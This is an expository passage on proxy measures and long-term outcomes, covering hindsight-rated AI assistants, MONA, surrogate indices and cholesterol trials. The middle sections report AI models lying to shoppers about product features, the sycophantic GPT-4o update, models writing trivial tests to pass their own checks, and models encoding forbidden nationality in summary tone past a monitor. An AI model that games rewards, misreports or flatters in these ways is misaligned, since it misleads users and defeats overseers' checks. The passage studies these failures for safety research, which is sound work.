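To see why this helps, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that option B has 8K resolution. An honest assistant would say that B's resolution is unknown and that C is the cheapest option known to have 8K. If B does have 8K, buying C scores only 1,010/1,438, or 0.70, because B is cheaper.

| What the assistant tells the customer | Customer buys | Utility the customer expects | True expected utility |
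|---|---|---|---|
| B has 8K | B | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| B's resolution is unknown, and C has 8K | C | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The false answer does slightly better if the customer rates the conversation straight afterwards, but the honest answer does much better if the customer rates it after learning the television's real resolution. With the later rating, the assistant's claim still affects what the customer buys, but it no longer affects what the evaluator believes about the purchase.

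This works only if the world model predicts the outcome without relying on the assistant's claims. The world model can then be useful even if it is inaccurate. When Liang and colleagues used the small assistant's own model to simulate outcomes, utility after PPO training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when they used the large model. They argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, because its words do not influence them. But it may still learn to exploit them. If the world model wrongly predicts that every expensive television has 8K resolution, the assistant will earn good ratings by recommending expensive televisions.

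The simulation must also run far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues show that if it covers N steps after the conversation, the part it leaves out can change the comparison between two answers by at most

g^(N+1) × R / (1 − g)

where g is the discount per step and R is the difference between the best and worst reward in a single step. If each step is a day, g is 0.99 and R is 1, a simulation of 100 days leaves out up to 36 units of value, and one of 500 days leaves out up to 0.65. The shopping task avoids this difficulty because the customer's requirement is either met or not as soon as the television arrives. Simulating the effects of career advice over ten years would be much harder.

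Hindsight also misses some errors when the evaluator sees only part of the outcome. In most of the experiments, customers learned about the item they had bought but not about the others. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. An assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that A was the only suitable option. The customer paid $180 too much, and nothing in the simulated outcome would have revealed it. Liang and colleagues also tried giving evaluators the full details of every option, which exposes this kind of omission, but outside a simulation people rarely learn so much about the options they rejected.

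### Real people and simulated judges

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked an assistant about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant, and buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

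| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same first ratings, although one gave much worse advice. The first rating did not correlate significantly with utility among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, but it did among those who used the other assistant. We would expect this difference if honest answers let people judge the advice better.

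These differences are large, but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios. Liang and colleagues prepared the assistants' answers in advance, so ten people judged the same answers from each model in each scenario. This is weaker evidence than 200 separate conversations, and the very small p-values in the paper may overstate how far the result applies to other purchases. Participants also took only about five minutes and spent none of their own money. They might have checked a $1,000 purchase more carefully.

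The training used simulated judges, so a separate check tested whether people would make the same choices. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same assistant as Llama-3.1-70B every time. This is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 75 per cent of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 18 attempts. The check also used ordinary training scenarios, whereas an assistant under strong optimisation pressure may find answers that the simulated judge would prefer and people would not.

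### What happened when OpenAI trained on thumbs-up ratings

The clearest case of training on immediate approval outside the laboratory comes from ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

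The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company cannot say how much of the problem came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

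OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Those tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so they probably shared the faults of those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

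In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating signal probably helped produce behaviour that OpenAI did not want, but nobody measured a long-term outcome, such as whether users later regretted the advice, so the case does not show how much worse off users were.

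The case also supports Christiano's concession that people can repair a failing proxy. OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release and began withdrawing the update on the third day. It could respond this quickly because the flattery was obvious to anyone who read it. OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice a model that was subtly too optimistic about people's business plans.

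### Practice scores and exam scores

Other evidence shows short-term and later measures diverging even when nobody has trained a model on the short-term one. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics problems in class and then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups for the practice. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers. The third had only their notes and textbook.

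| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice score | Later exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Practice scores ranked the two AI tools correctly, but misleadingly made both look far better than a textbook without AI. A school that chose by practice scores would have picked GPT Tutor, expected a large improvement and found none in the exam.

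*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them. Practice scores normally reflect what students have learned, but copying answers raises the score without any learning. Those students did not think they had learned less, so asking them to rate the tool would not have revealed the problem either. The exam was in the same session as the practice, and the lessons covered about 15 per cent of the curriculum, so the experiment does not show how much students lose over a year.

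*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI systems with a good mentor, who cares more about a person's growth than about immediate results.

### Ratings of conversations that may harm the user

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied the ratings that people gave to Claude, an AI assistant. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead someone to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments or let the AI make personal decisions for them. Examples include confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them and writing all of a user's messages in a romance.

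Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent (about one in 1,300) of a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The harmful features may not have caused the higher approval. People choose whether to rate, and a person who asks for reassurance may be easier to please than one who asks for working code, although the pattern was similar across subjects. We also do not know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

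Ratings were lower when users had seen the consequences. In some conversations, users had acted on the AI's advice and come back to say that they regretted it. Conversations with signs that a user's actions or value judgments had gone wrong received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more approval than average, probably because they had not realised their mistake. Asking for ratings later would therefore help with regretted actions and value judgments, but would do little about false beliefs that users have not noticed.

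Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would push an assistant towards disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. The rate of disempowering answers changed little as the reward model chose from more samples, whereas raw thumbs-up ratings would have led one to expect a clear preference for them. A developer can therefore remove some of the bias in user approval by combining it with other standards, though choosing the best of 32 answers applies much weaker pressure than a full training run.

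Trials of AI as a companion have so far been less informative. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomised a chatbot's voice and the topics of conversation for about a thousand people over four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. They also did not train the chatbot on participants' approval, so the trial cannot show what such training would do.

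### Judging each step before its outcome

RLHS lets the evaluator see more of the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose nearly the opposite. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step for everything that follows it. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of its likely future effects

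The overseer's approval does the work of a value function. The overseer must give it without seeing what the step actually led to.

MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI system takes an undesirable early step that increases a later reward. For example, suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It is rewarded first for the correctness of the tests and then for the share of them that the program passes. Thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, thorough tests lead to a total reward of 1.5 and trivial tests to 1.9, so the system learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, the first step earns 0.9 either way, so if the overseer even slightly prefers thorough tests, the system learns to write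 those.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model made by Google. They used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA. The only difference was whether the reward for the program could influence how the model learned to write tests. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

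In their next experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the summary. They built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA decided about as well as the permitted information allowed, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

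MONA would probably not have prevented the failure of the GPT-4o update, because flattery earns its thumbs-up in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy. They also note that a model in the programming task could still cheat in one step, by writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. They argue that people can detect and prevent such single-step tricks more easily than tricks spread over several steps.

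The MONA paper discusses RLHS and disagrees with it about the use of outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the overseer let a separate, fixed copy of the model make the decision and based its approval on the result. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to that copy through the tone of its summaries, so using a simulated outcome brought back the behaviour that MONA was meant to prevent.

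The two methods suit different failures. In the shopping task, the outcome was a fact about a television that the assistant could not change, and the problem was the user's forecast. In the loan task, training on the measured outcome rewarded the use of forbidden information, so ignoring that outcome was safer. The choice between the methods depends on whether the later measurement or the overseer's forecast is more trustworthy.

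### The price of relying on an overseer

An overseer will not approve a good plan that looks like a mistake. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert commentators and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. They therefore proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate, and not for the systems of the time, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

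The overseer may also be wrong about ordinary plans. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues used a grid world in which a program is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the task when a box falls in. A program that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with a box, then push both boxes in and collect the reward twice.

With accurate approval, a program that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box and stopped. It did this less reliably when the researchers added random errors to the approval. Optimising over several steps made up for some of the errors, but optimising over too many brought back the trick with the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate number of steps gave good results. The researchers could find that number because they knew what the trick was. Someone who didn't know would have trouble telling whether a program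 had become more competent or had learned to cheat, since both would earn more reward.

Systematic errors by the overseer are harder to deal with than random ones. If an overseer consistently prefers confident explanations to accurate ones, MONA will train the system to give confident explanations. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a deception that is rewarded several steps later, but the system still gains from misleading the overseer about the current step.

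Basing approval on a better forecaster's predictions does not always help. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who sets approval using a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each loan summary will lead to correct decisions. The traders might notice the hidden signs of nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to score well.

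## Predicting the outcome from several early measures

A single early measure can miss harm that an action does by another route. The clinic's records suggested that the appetite pill would improve later health by 1.6, but health fell by 0.4 because the pill kept people awake. Suppose the clinic had also recorded how well people slept during the trial week, and that regular working hours improve health only by improving sleep. A regression of later health on both measures compares people who sleep equally well, so it gives weight loss its true value of 0.3 per unit. It also counts the 1.0 of health that the pill takes away through lost sleep:

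forecast = 0.3 × 2 − 1.0 = −0.4

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed this idea into a general method. A surrogate index is a prediction of V from several early measures together. The method needs two sets of data. The old data contain the early measures and V, but need not show who received any treatment. The new experiment shows who received the treatment and what the early measures were, but V has not arrived yet. The analyst then takes three steps:

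1. Use the old data to fit a model that predicts V from the early measures and from background facts such as age.
2. Use the model to compute a predicted V for each person in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

With a linear model, this means multiplying the treatment effect on each early measure by that measure's weight and adding the results, as in the pill example. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers with several early results often play down those not statistically significant and judge the rest by eye. The index replaces that judgment with weights based on how well each measure predicts V.

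### What has to be true

The result equals the true effect on V if three assumptions hold:

- **Random assignment or its equivalent.** The treated and control groups must be alike at the start, after any adjustment for background facts.
- **Surrogacy.** The surrogacy condition must hold for all the early measures taken together.
- **Comparability.** People with the same early measures and background must have the same distribution of V in the old data and in the new experiment. The old data must also cover every combination of measures that occurs in the experiment.

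The two datasets cannot reveal a failure of surrogacy or comparability, because neither records both the treatment and V for the same people.

Adding measures makes surrogacy more plausible. A school programme may raise later wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, and a mathematics test would measure only the first of these. Several measures also help when each measures the same thing with some error, as a written and an oral exam might. Surrogacy can still fail in both cases, because the programme may also affect wages through something that none of the tests measure.

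Athey and colleagues derive bounds on the index's error. If the treatment changes expected V by at most c among people with the same early measures, the index is wrong by at most c. If comparability fails instead, and expected V in the old data is off by up to c for people with given measures, the error can approach 2c, but only when the treatment moves the measures so far that the treated and control groups hardly overlap. If the treatment barely moves the measures, the same fault in the old data causes almost no error. Comparability therefore matters more under strong optimisation, which favours actions that move the measures a long way.

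### A test on nine years of job-training data

In the late 1980s, an experiment in California randomly assigned welfare recipients to GAIN, a programme that helped them find work, or to a control group. Athey and colleagues treated the Riverside site, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, as a new experiment and set aside its long-run outcomes. They used data on 13,725 people from three other sites as the old data, ignoring who had been in the programme. They then predicted the average employment rate over nine years from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt.

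The programme in fact raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with a simpler forecast that the average effect so far would continue.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The effect was large at first and then faded, so the simpler forecast was too high for years. The index allowed for this because, in the old data, early employment only partly predicted employment years later. With six quarters of data, the index also estimated the gain in quarterly earnings at $239, close to the true $249.

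The early measures did much better here than in the JTPA study, partly because Riverside had a control group to compare with. The test was also fairly demanding, because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more into training.

But the nine-year average includes the early quarters, so after six quarters a sixth of the outcome was already known. Choosing six quarters also depends on hindsight. With one quarter of data, the index put the effect at about a sixth of its true size, and its standard error of 0.3 points did not reflect this error. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have matched long-run results, so that researchers could use the six-quarter version for similar programmes.

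### Common causes that nobody recorded

Even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures, an index built from them can be misleading. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of free time, which makes subscribers to a streaming service both watch more and stay longer. If free time isn't recorded, the weight on viewing estimated from the old data includes some of free time's effect, and the index exaggerates the benefit of changes that increase viewing. Randomising the new change does not correct this weight, because it is estimated from the old data.

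When an index combines several measures, one inflated weight can reverse its sign. Suppose each extra hour of viewing adds 0.2 to a retention score and each extra day with a visit adds 0.6. Free time inflates the weight on hours to 0.7 but leaves the weight on days correct. A change that plays the next episode automatically adds 2 hours of viewing but costs one day with a visit:

index: 0.7 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.8

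true effect: 0.2 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2

This reversal occurs even if everyone responds in the same way. Bibaut and colleagues describe another, similar to the clinic's demanding diet programme, in which viewing rises among subscribers who would have stayed anyway and falls slightly among those likely to leave. A company that has run many experiments can avoid some of these errors by using those experiments to learn the weights.

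Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, offer a repair for researchers who have only one experiment and observational data. It uses two imperfect indicators of the unrecorded cause. In a job-training study, that cause might be ability or motivation, and the indicators might be:

- a test taken before the programme, which must not affect early employment or be affected by it, and which both datasets must include
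- a survey of people's confidence in looking for work, which must not help to predict later earnings once early employment and the unrecorded cause are known, and which only the old data must include

Adding the test to an ordinary index would remove only part of the bias, because a noisy test accounts for only part of ability. Ability would still cause some of the error in predicted earnings, so the error would be correlated with the survey answers. In a linear model, the repair is to choose the weights on early employment and the test so that the error is uncorrelated with both early employment and the survey answers.

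Hung and Chen applied their method to Job Corps, an American training programme, and their estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. The method assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures, so it would not have corrected the clinic's forecast if nobody had recorded sleep. It also assumes that the test reflects ability equally well in both datasets.

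### Changes that stay switched on

A training course ends, but companies usually intend product changes to be permanent. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the ordinary index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that has stopped. In the earlier example, an app's extra notifications shrink its audience by 2 per cent a month. After a one-month test, even a perfect index would predict that visits in month twelve will be 2 per cent lower, which is correct if the notifications stop. If they continue, visits that month will be 12 per cent lower, and the first month's measures do not reflect the later damage.

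Huang and colleagues instead predict the next period's measures with the change still in place, then use those predictions to forecast the period after, and so on. In two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this method reduced bias by about 60 per cent on average compared with two simpler forecasts. It still relies on later periods following the same pattern as the measured ones.

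Evidence from the delivery company DoorDash also suggests that the usual assumptions often fail on platforms. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used the first 20 days of 196 experiments to predict results on day 55. If surrogacy and comparability both hold and the relations are linear, treatment effects should follow the same trend as the outcomes, but they did not (p = 0.00002). Hartog and colleagues had only daily averages for each group, so they could not test an index built from individual users' data.

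### How accurate the estimates are

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) made the broadest comparison with real long-run results in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. They used nine randomised trials in development economics, which tested interventions such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy and followed people for between 5 and 20 years. They hid the late outcomes, built indices from the control groups' data and compared the estimates with the true effects, which averaged 0.105 standard deviations. The indices' estimates were too low by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, depending on the version, so they captured roughly half the effect or less.

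The most likely reason is that the treatments also affected the outcome in ways that no survey had recorded. Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction models, because predicted outcomes varied much less than real ones. This difference is weaker evidence, since even a perfectly calibrated prediction varies less than the outcome it predicts.

Missing routes can therefore make an index too low, while unrecorded common causes often make it too high, so the two errors may partly cancel. Adding background facts should reduce the bias from common causes, and when Bernard and colleagues added them to their preferred version, the average shortfall grew from 0.050 to 0.064.

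Researchers also cannot identify a good index by how well it predicts V in the old data. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92 in these trials, but it was not clearly related to the error in the estimated effect. For example, household wealth may predict a child's later schooling very well but provide no information about the effect of a deworming pill.

The estimates also look more certain than they are. Their standard errors averaged 52 per cent of those from the real long-run outcomes, because the index leaves out the variation in V that the early measures cannot predict. With plenty of old data and a calibrated model, the index's standard error is roughly the real outcome's multiplied by the correlation between the index and V. A correlation of 0.3 would make it less than a third as large, so a worse predictor gives a narrower interval. Sigerson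 and colleagues warn that these intervals do not account for the risk of unrecorded common causes.

A 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora shows how serious that risk can be. Its researchers compared the true effects of advertising with estimates from a range of observational methods, including some that followed the same listeners over time. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. One plausible reason is that the keenest listeners also hear the most advertisements. A surrogate index built from observational data faces the same problem, although the comparison did not test one.

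### When a biased estimate still leads to a good decision

A company deciding whether to adopt a change may need to know only whether its effect on V is positive or negative. An index that halves every effect still leads to the right decision, provided that V already includes the change's costs. If the company subtracts costs afterwards, it can decide wrongly. For example, it would reject a change that costs $30 per customer and gains $40, because the index predicts a gain of only $20.

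Netflix's 95 per cent agreement over 200 experiments concerns such decisions. The researchers used the early version of the long-term outcome rather than an elaborate index, so a better index could have corrected at most 5 per cent of the decisions. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that this simple forecast is often hard to beat. It works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, or for monthly use when a test lasts less than a month.

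Agreement is a lenient standard, though. Suppose a company would adopt 20 of 200 changes if it knew their long-term effects. A rule that rejected every change would agree with the right decision 90 per cent of the time. A rule with 95 per cent agreement could still miss half of the 20 good changes.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) measured the value of decisions about which digital subscribers the *Boston Globe* should offer a discount to. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, 806 received a price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Yang and colleagues built an index from six months of revenue and article reading, and used it to choose who should get the discount. Eighteen months after the start, they used the revenue the newspaper had actually received to compare this policy with others.

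Policies based on early revenue alone did not detectably beat offering no discounts. This is understandable, because early revenue includes all the cost of a discount and little of the benefit. The discount costs $15.52 over eight weeks for a subscriber who would have stayed anyway, whereas keeping a subscriber for another year brings in about $360. The index policy did beat offering no discounts, except when it used only the first month of data, before the discount had ended.

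A policy based on the true 18-month revenue earned an estimated $8 more per subscriber than the index policy (95 per cent confidence interval from $5 less to $24 more). The two policies treated 28 per cent of subscribers differently, but for many of them the choice must have made little difference. A loss of $24 would still not be trivial, given that the newspaper expected to gain $40 per subscriber over three years from a similar policy. That $40 was itself a forecast from an index.

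### Training a system to raise the index

When a team uses an index to pick the best of many changes, rather than to estimate the effect of one it has already designed, the optimizer's curse applies, as it does with any noisy measure. The winning change will usually do less good than its index predicts, though it may still be a very good choice.

A system trained to raise the index can do worse, because it creates options that the old data don't contain. Athey and colleagues compare an informative advertisement with clickbait. The table uses made-up numbers for their example and adds a clickbait advertisement that leads to a long quiz. The old data contain only informative advertisements, and each click predicts 0.3 purchases. A model that uses both clicks and long visits predicts 0.05 purchases for each click, plus 0.5 for each long visit.

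| Per 1,000 viewers | Clicks | Long visits | Forecast from clicks | Forecast from both | Actual purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 40 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Clickbait | 120 | 4 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Clickbait with a quiz | 120 | 60 | 36 | 36 | 2 |

Adding long visits makes the index rank ordinary clickbait below the informative advertisement. That may be enough if nobody is trying to raise long visits. But a system rewarded for raising the index benefits from finding the quiz, which produces long visits without any interest in the product. A further measure, such as whether people look at the price, would reveal this lack of interest, and the system would have to raise that measure too. More measures make the index harder to exploit, but each also gives the system something else it can raise without raising V.

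The quiz breaks comparability, because a long visit no longer implies as much interest as it did in the old data. Yang and colleagues describe how this could happen at the *Globe*. If only devoted subscribers normally read certain sections, and a promotion draws casual readers to them, the index will treat those readers as devoted and overestimate how long they will stay. The system may also produce combinations of measures that the old data do not contain, and the model's predictions for these are guesses.

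Surrogacy is more likely to fail when actions have unmeasured side effects. An action that raises the recorded measures by sacrificing something unrecorded scores better than one that protects both, so training favours it.

Random assignment can disappear once a system decides whom to treat. If the system offers discounts only to subscribers who seem likely to respond, those subscribers already differ from the rest before they receive an offer. In the *Globe*'s second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept some randomness in the assignment. They recomputed the best policy on many random resamples of the data and set each subscriber's chance of treatment to the share of resamples in which treatment looked best. Subscribers for whom the evidence was unclear could therefore end up in either group, so the newspaper could still compare similar people with and without an offer.

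## Testing a signal against many past interventions

A surrogate index is estimated from differences between people. An organisation that has already tried many interventions and waited for the results can instead compare the interventions, to check whether treatment effects on S predict treatment effects on V.

The two comparisons can give different results. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clicks. People who click more may also buy more, even though making a page more like clickbait reduces sales. Suppose an online shop finds that each extra click is associated with 0.1 more purchases over the next six months. It has also tested four changes to its website and waited six months for the results. The table shows the effects per 100 visitors.

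| Change | Effect on clicks | Purchases forecast from the records | Actual effect on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing headlines | +30 | +3 | −4 |
| Larger pictures | +10 | +1 | −1 |
| Fuller descriptions in the list | −10 | −1 | +1 |
| Prices shown in the list | −30 | −3 | +4 |

The records correctly show clicks and purchases rising together, because keen shoppers do more of both. But none of the changes made shoppers keener. Teasing headlines attracted clicks from people who then found nothing they wanted, while showing prices in the list saved people a click. Across the four tests, each extra click went with 0.13 fewer purchases. A shop that chose by clicks would have adopted both harmful changes and rejected both good ones.

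Medical statisticians have separated these two kinds of evidence since 2000, when Buyse and colleagues distinguished individual-level from trial-level surrogates, according to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*. An individual-level surrogate is correlated with the outcome across patients. A surrogate is trial-level if a treatment's average effect on it predicts the treatment's average effect on the outcome. In the shop, clicks are an almost perfect trial-level surrogate, but a rise in clicks predicts a worse outcome.

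Correlations across people can still help to shortlist signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) screened hundreds of candidate signals at Pinterest for behaviour that came before occasional users became regular ones. Clicks looked like a good sign on one scale, but a bad sign once the researchers allowed for how many images each user had seen. Saving images looked like a good sign either way. The researchers used these results to choose which signals to test in randomised experiments.

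### Two kinds of cholesterol

People with high LDL cholesterol or low HDL cholesterol have more heart disease, so both once looked like promising signals of whether a new drug would prevent it. Trials of many treatments have since found that lowering LDL tends to reduce heart disease, but that raising HDL generally does not.

For LDL, the largest body of evidence comes from statins, which reduce the liver's production of cholesterol. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* (Soran, Dent and Durrington, 2017) cites pooled trials in which each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL lowered the risk of heart disease and stroke by 22 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 20 to 24 per cent). For scale, European guidelines at the time set a target below 1.8 mmol/L for patients at very high risk.

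In 2016 Silverman and colleagues compared statins with other ways of lowering LDL cholesterol. They pooled 49 trials with 312,175 participants, according to Newswise. The other treatments included diets, ezetimibe (which blocks cholesterol absorption in the gut), drugs that bind bile acids, and intestinal bypass surgery. HealthDay (2016) reports that for each 1 mmol/L drop in LDL, cardiovascular risk fell by 25 per cent with these treatments and by 23 per cent with statins.

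The comparison covers a narrower range of treatments than it seems to. About half of the trials tested statins, and only four tested diets, according to a commentator quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal. The treatments also share a final step, in which the liver makes more LDL receptors, the proteins that remove LDL from the blood. In *Study Compares Statins With Other Cholesterol-Lowering Drugs*, Potts quotes the researchers' conclusion, which covers only treatments that work this way.

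Evolocumab, a newer injected drug, also increases the number of receptors. In two early studies that Soran and colleagues describe, it lowered LDL by about 1.9 mmol/L and cardiovascular events by 53 per cent (confidence interval 22 to 72 per cent). The rate from the statin trials predicts a 37 per cent reduction, well within that interval. *Reasons Why Combination Therapy Should Be the New Standard of Care* reports that in a later trial, FOURIER, the main outcomes fell by only 15 and 20 per cent over 2.2 years. The early result was probably partly luck, although two years may also be too short to show the full benefit. People born with genes that lower LDL by 1 mmol/L have about half the usual risk, presumably because their LDL has been low all their lives. The value of a unit of S can therefore depend on how long the change lasts.

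HDL did much worse as a signal. *Effect of HDL-Raising Drugs on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Kaur, Pandey and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that people's risk of cardiovascular disease is 2 to 3 per cent lower for each extra milligram per decilitre (mg/dL) of HDL. On that basis, raising HDL by 30 per cent from 40 mg/dL should lower the risk by about 22 to 31 per cent. The drug dalcetrapib raised HDL by about that much while hardly changing LDL, but it did not reduce cardiovascular events.

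Kaur and colleagues pooled 12 trials of three classes of HDL-raising drug, with 26,858 patients. Deaths were about as common with the drugs as without them (odds ratio 1.07, confidence interval 0.98 to 1.16). The odds ratio for non-fatal heart attacks was 0.93, and the most favourable value in the confidence interval was a 14 per cent reduction. Drugs that raised HDL more did not do better, but that comparison used at most six trials, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

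One of the three classes, the fibrates, did reduce non-fatal heart attacks, by about 21 per cent. Kaur and colleagues think this may be because fibrates also lower triglycerides, another fat in the blood. If raising HDL were the cause, the other two classes should have shown a benefit too.

### Why agreement between different mechanisms counts for more

A treatment's effect on V per unit change in S includes both the benefit that comes through S and any effect the treatment has on V in other ways. If every trial tests the same drug, every result includes that drug's side effects. Another hundred trials would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't separate the two parts.

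Suppose the benefit per unit of S averages 10 across all possible drug classes, and side effects move each class above or below this with a standard deviation of 6. Each trial adds a sampling error with a standard deviation of 4. If the trials are spread evenly across the classes, the error in the estimated average benefit has a variance of

6² / number of classes + 4² / number of trials

| Trials | Classes | Standard deviation of the error |
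|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.6 |

Twenty trials spread across five classes are far more informative than a thousand trials of one. They also show how much the classes differ, which trials of a single class cannot show. A new class will have its own side effects, so its benefit remains uncertain, but researchers can use the differences among the five classes to estimate how uncertain it is.

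This reasoning assumes that the classes' side effects are independent. If every drug that raises S also raises blood pressure, the classes will agree but all be misleading. Similarly, to estimate the benefit that comes through S, Bibaut and colleagues require the direct effects on V to be unrelated to the effects on S across experiments. If this condition fails, the relation between the effects on S and V may still forecast the results of similar interventions, but it provides little evidence about an intervention that works in a new way.

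Niacin, a vitamin prescribed in large doses, is an exception to LDL's good record. It lowers LDL and raises HDL, yet Soran and colleagues report no reduction in cardiovascular disease or deaths when it was added to statins in two large trials, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE. They suggest that niacin's other effects may have cancelled the benefit. Torcetrapib is another exception, because it lowered LDL but increased deaths.

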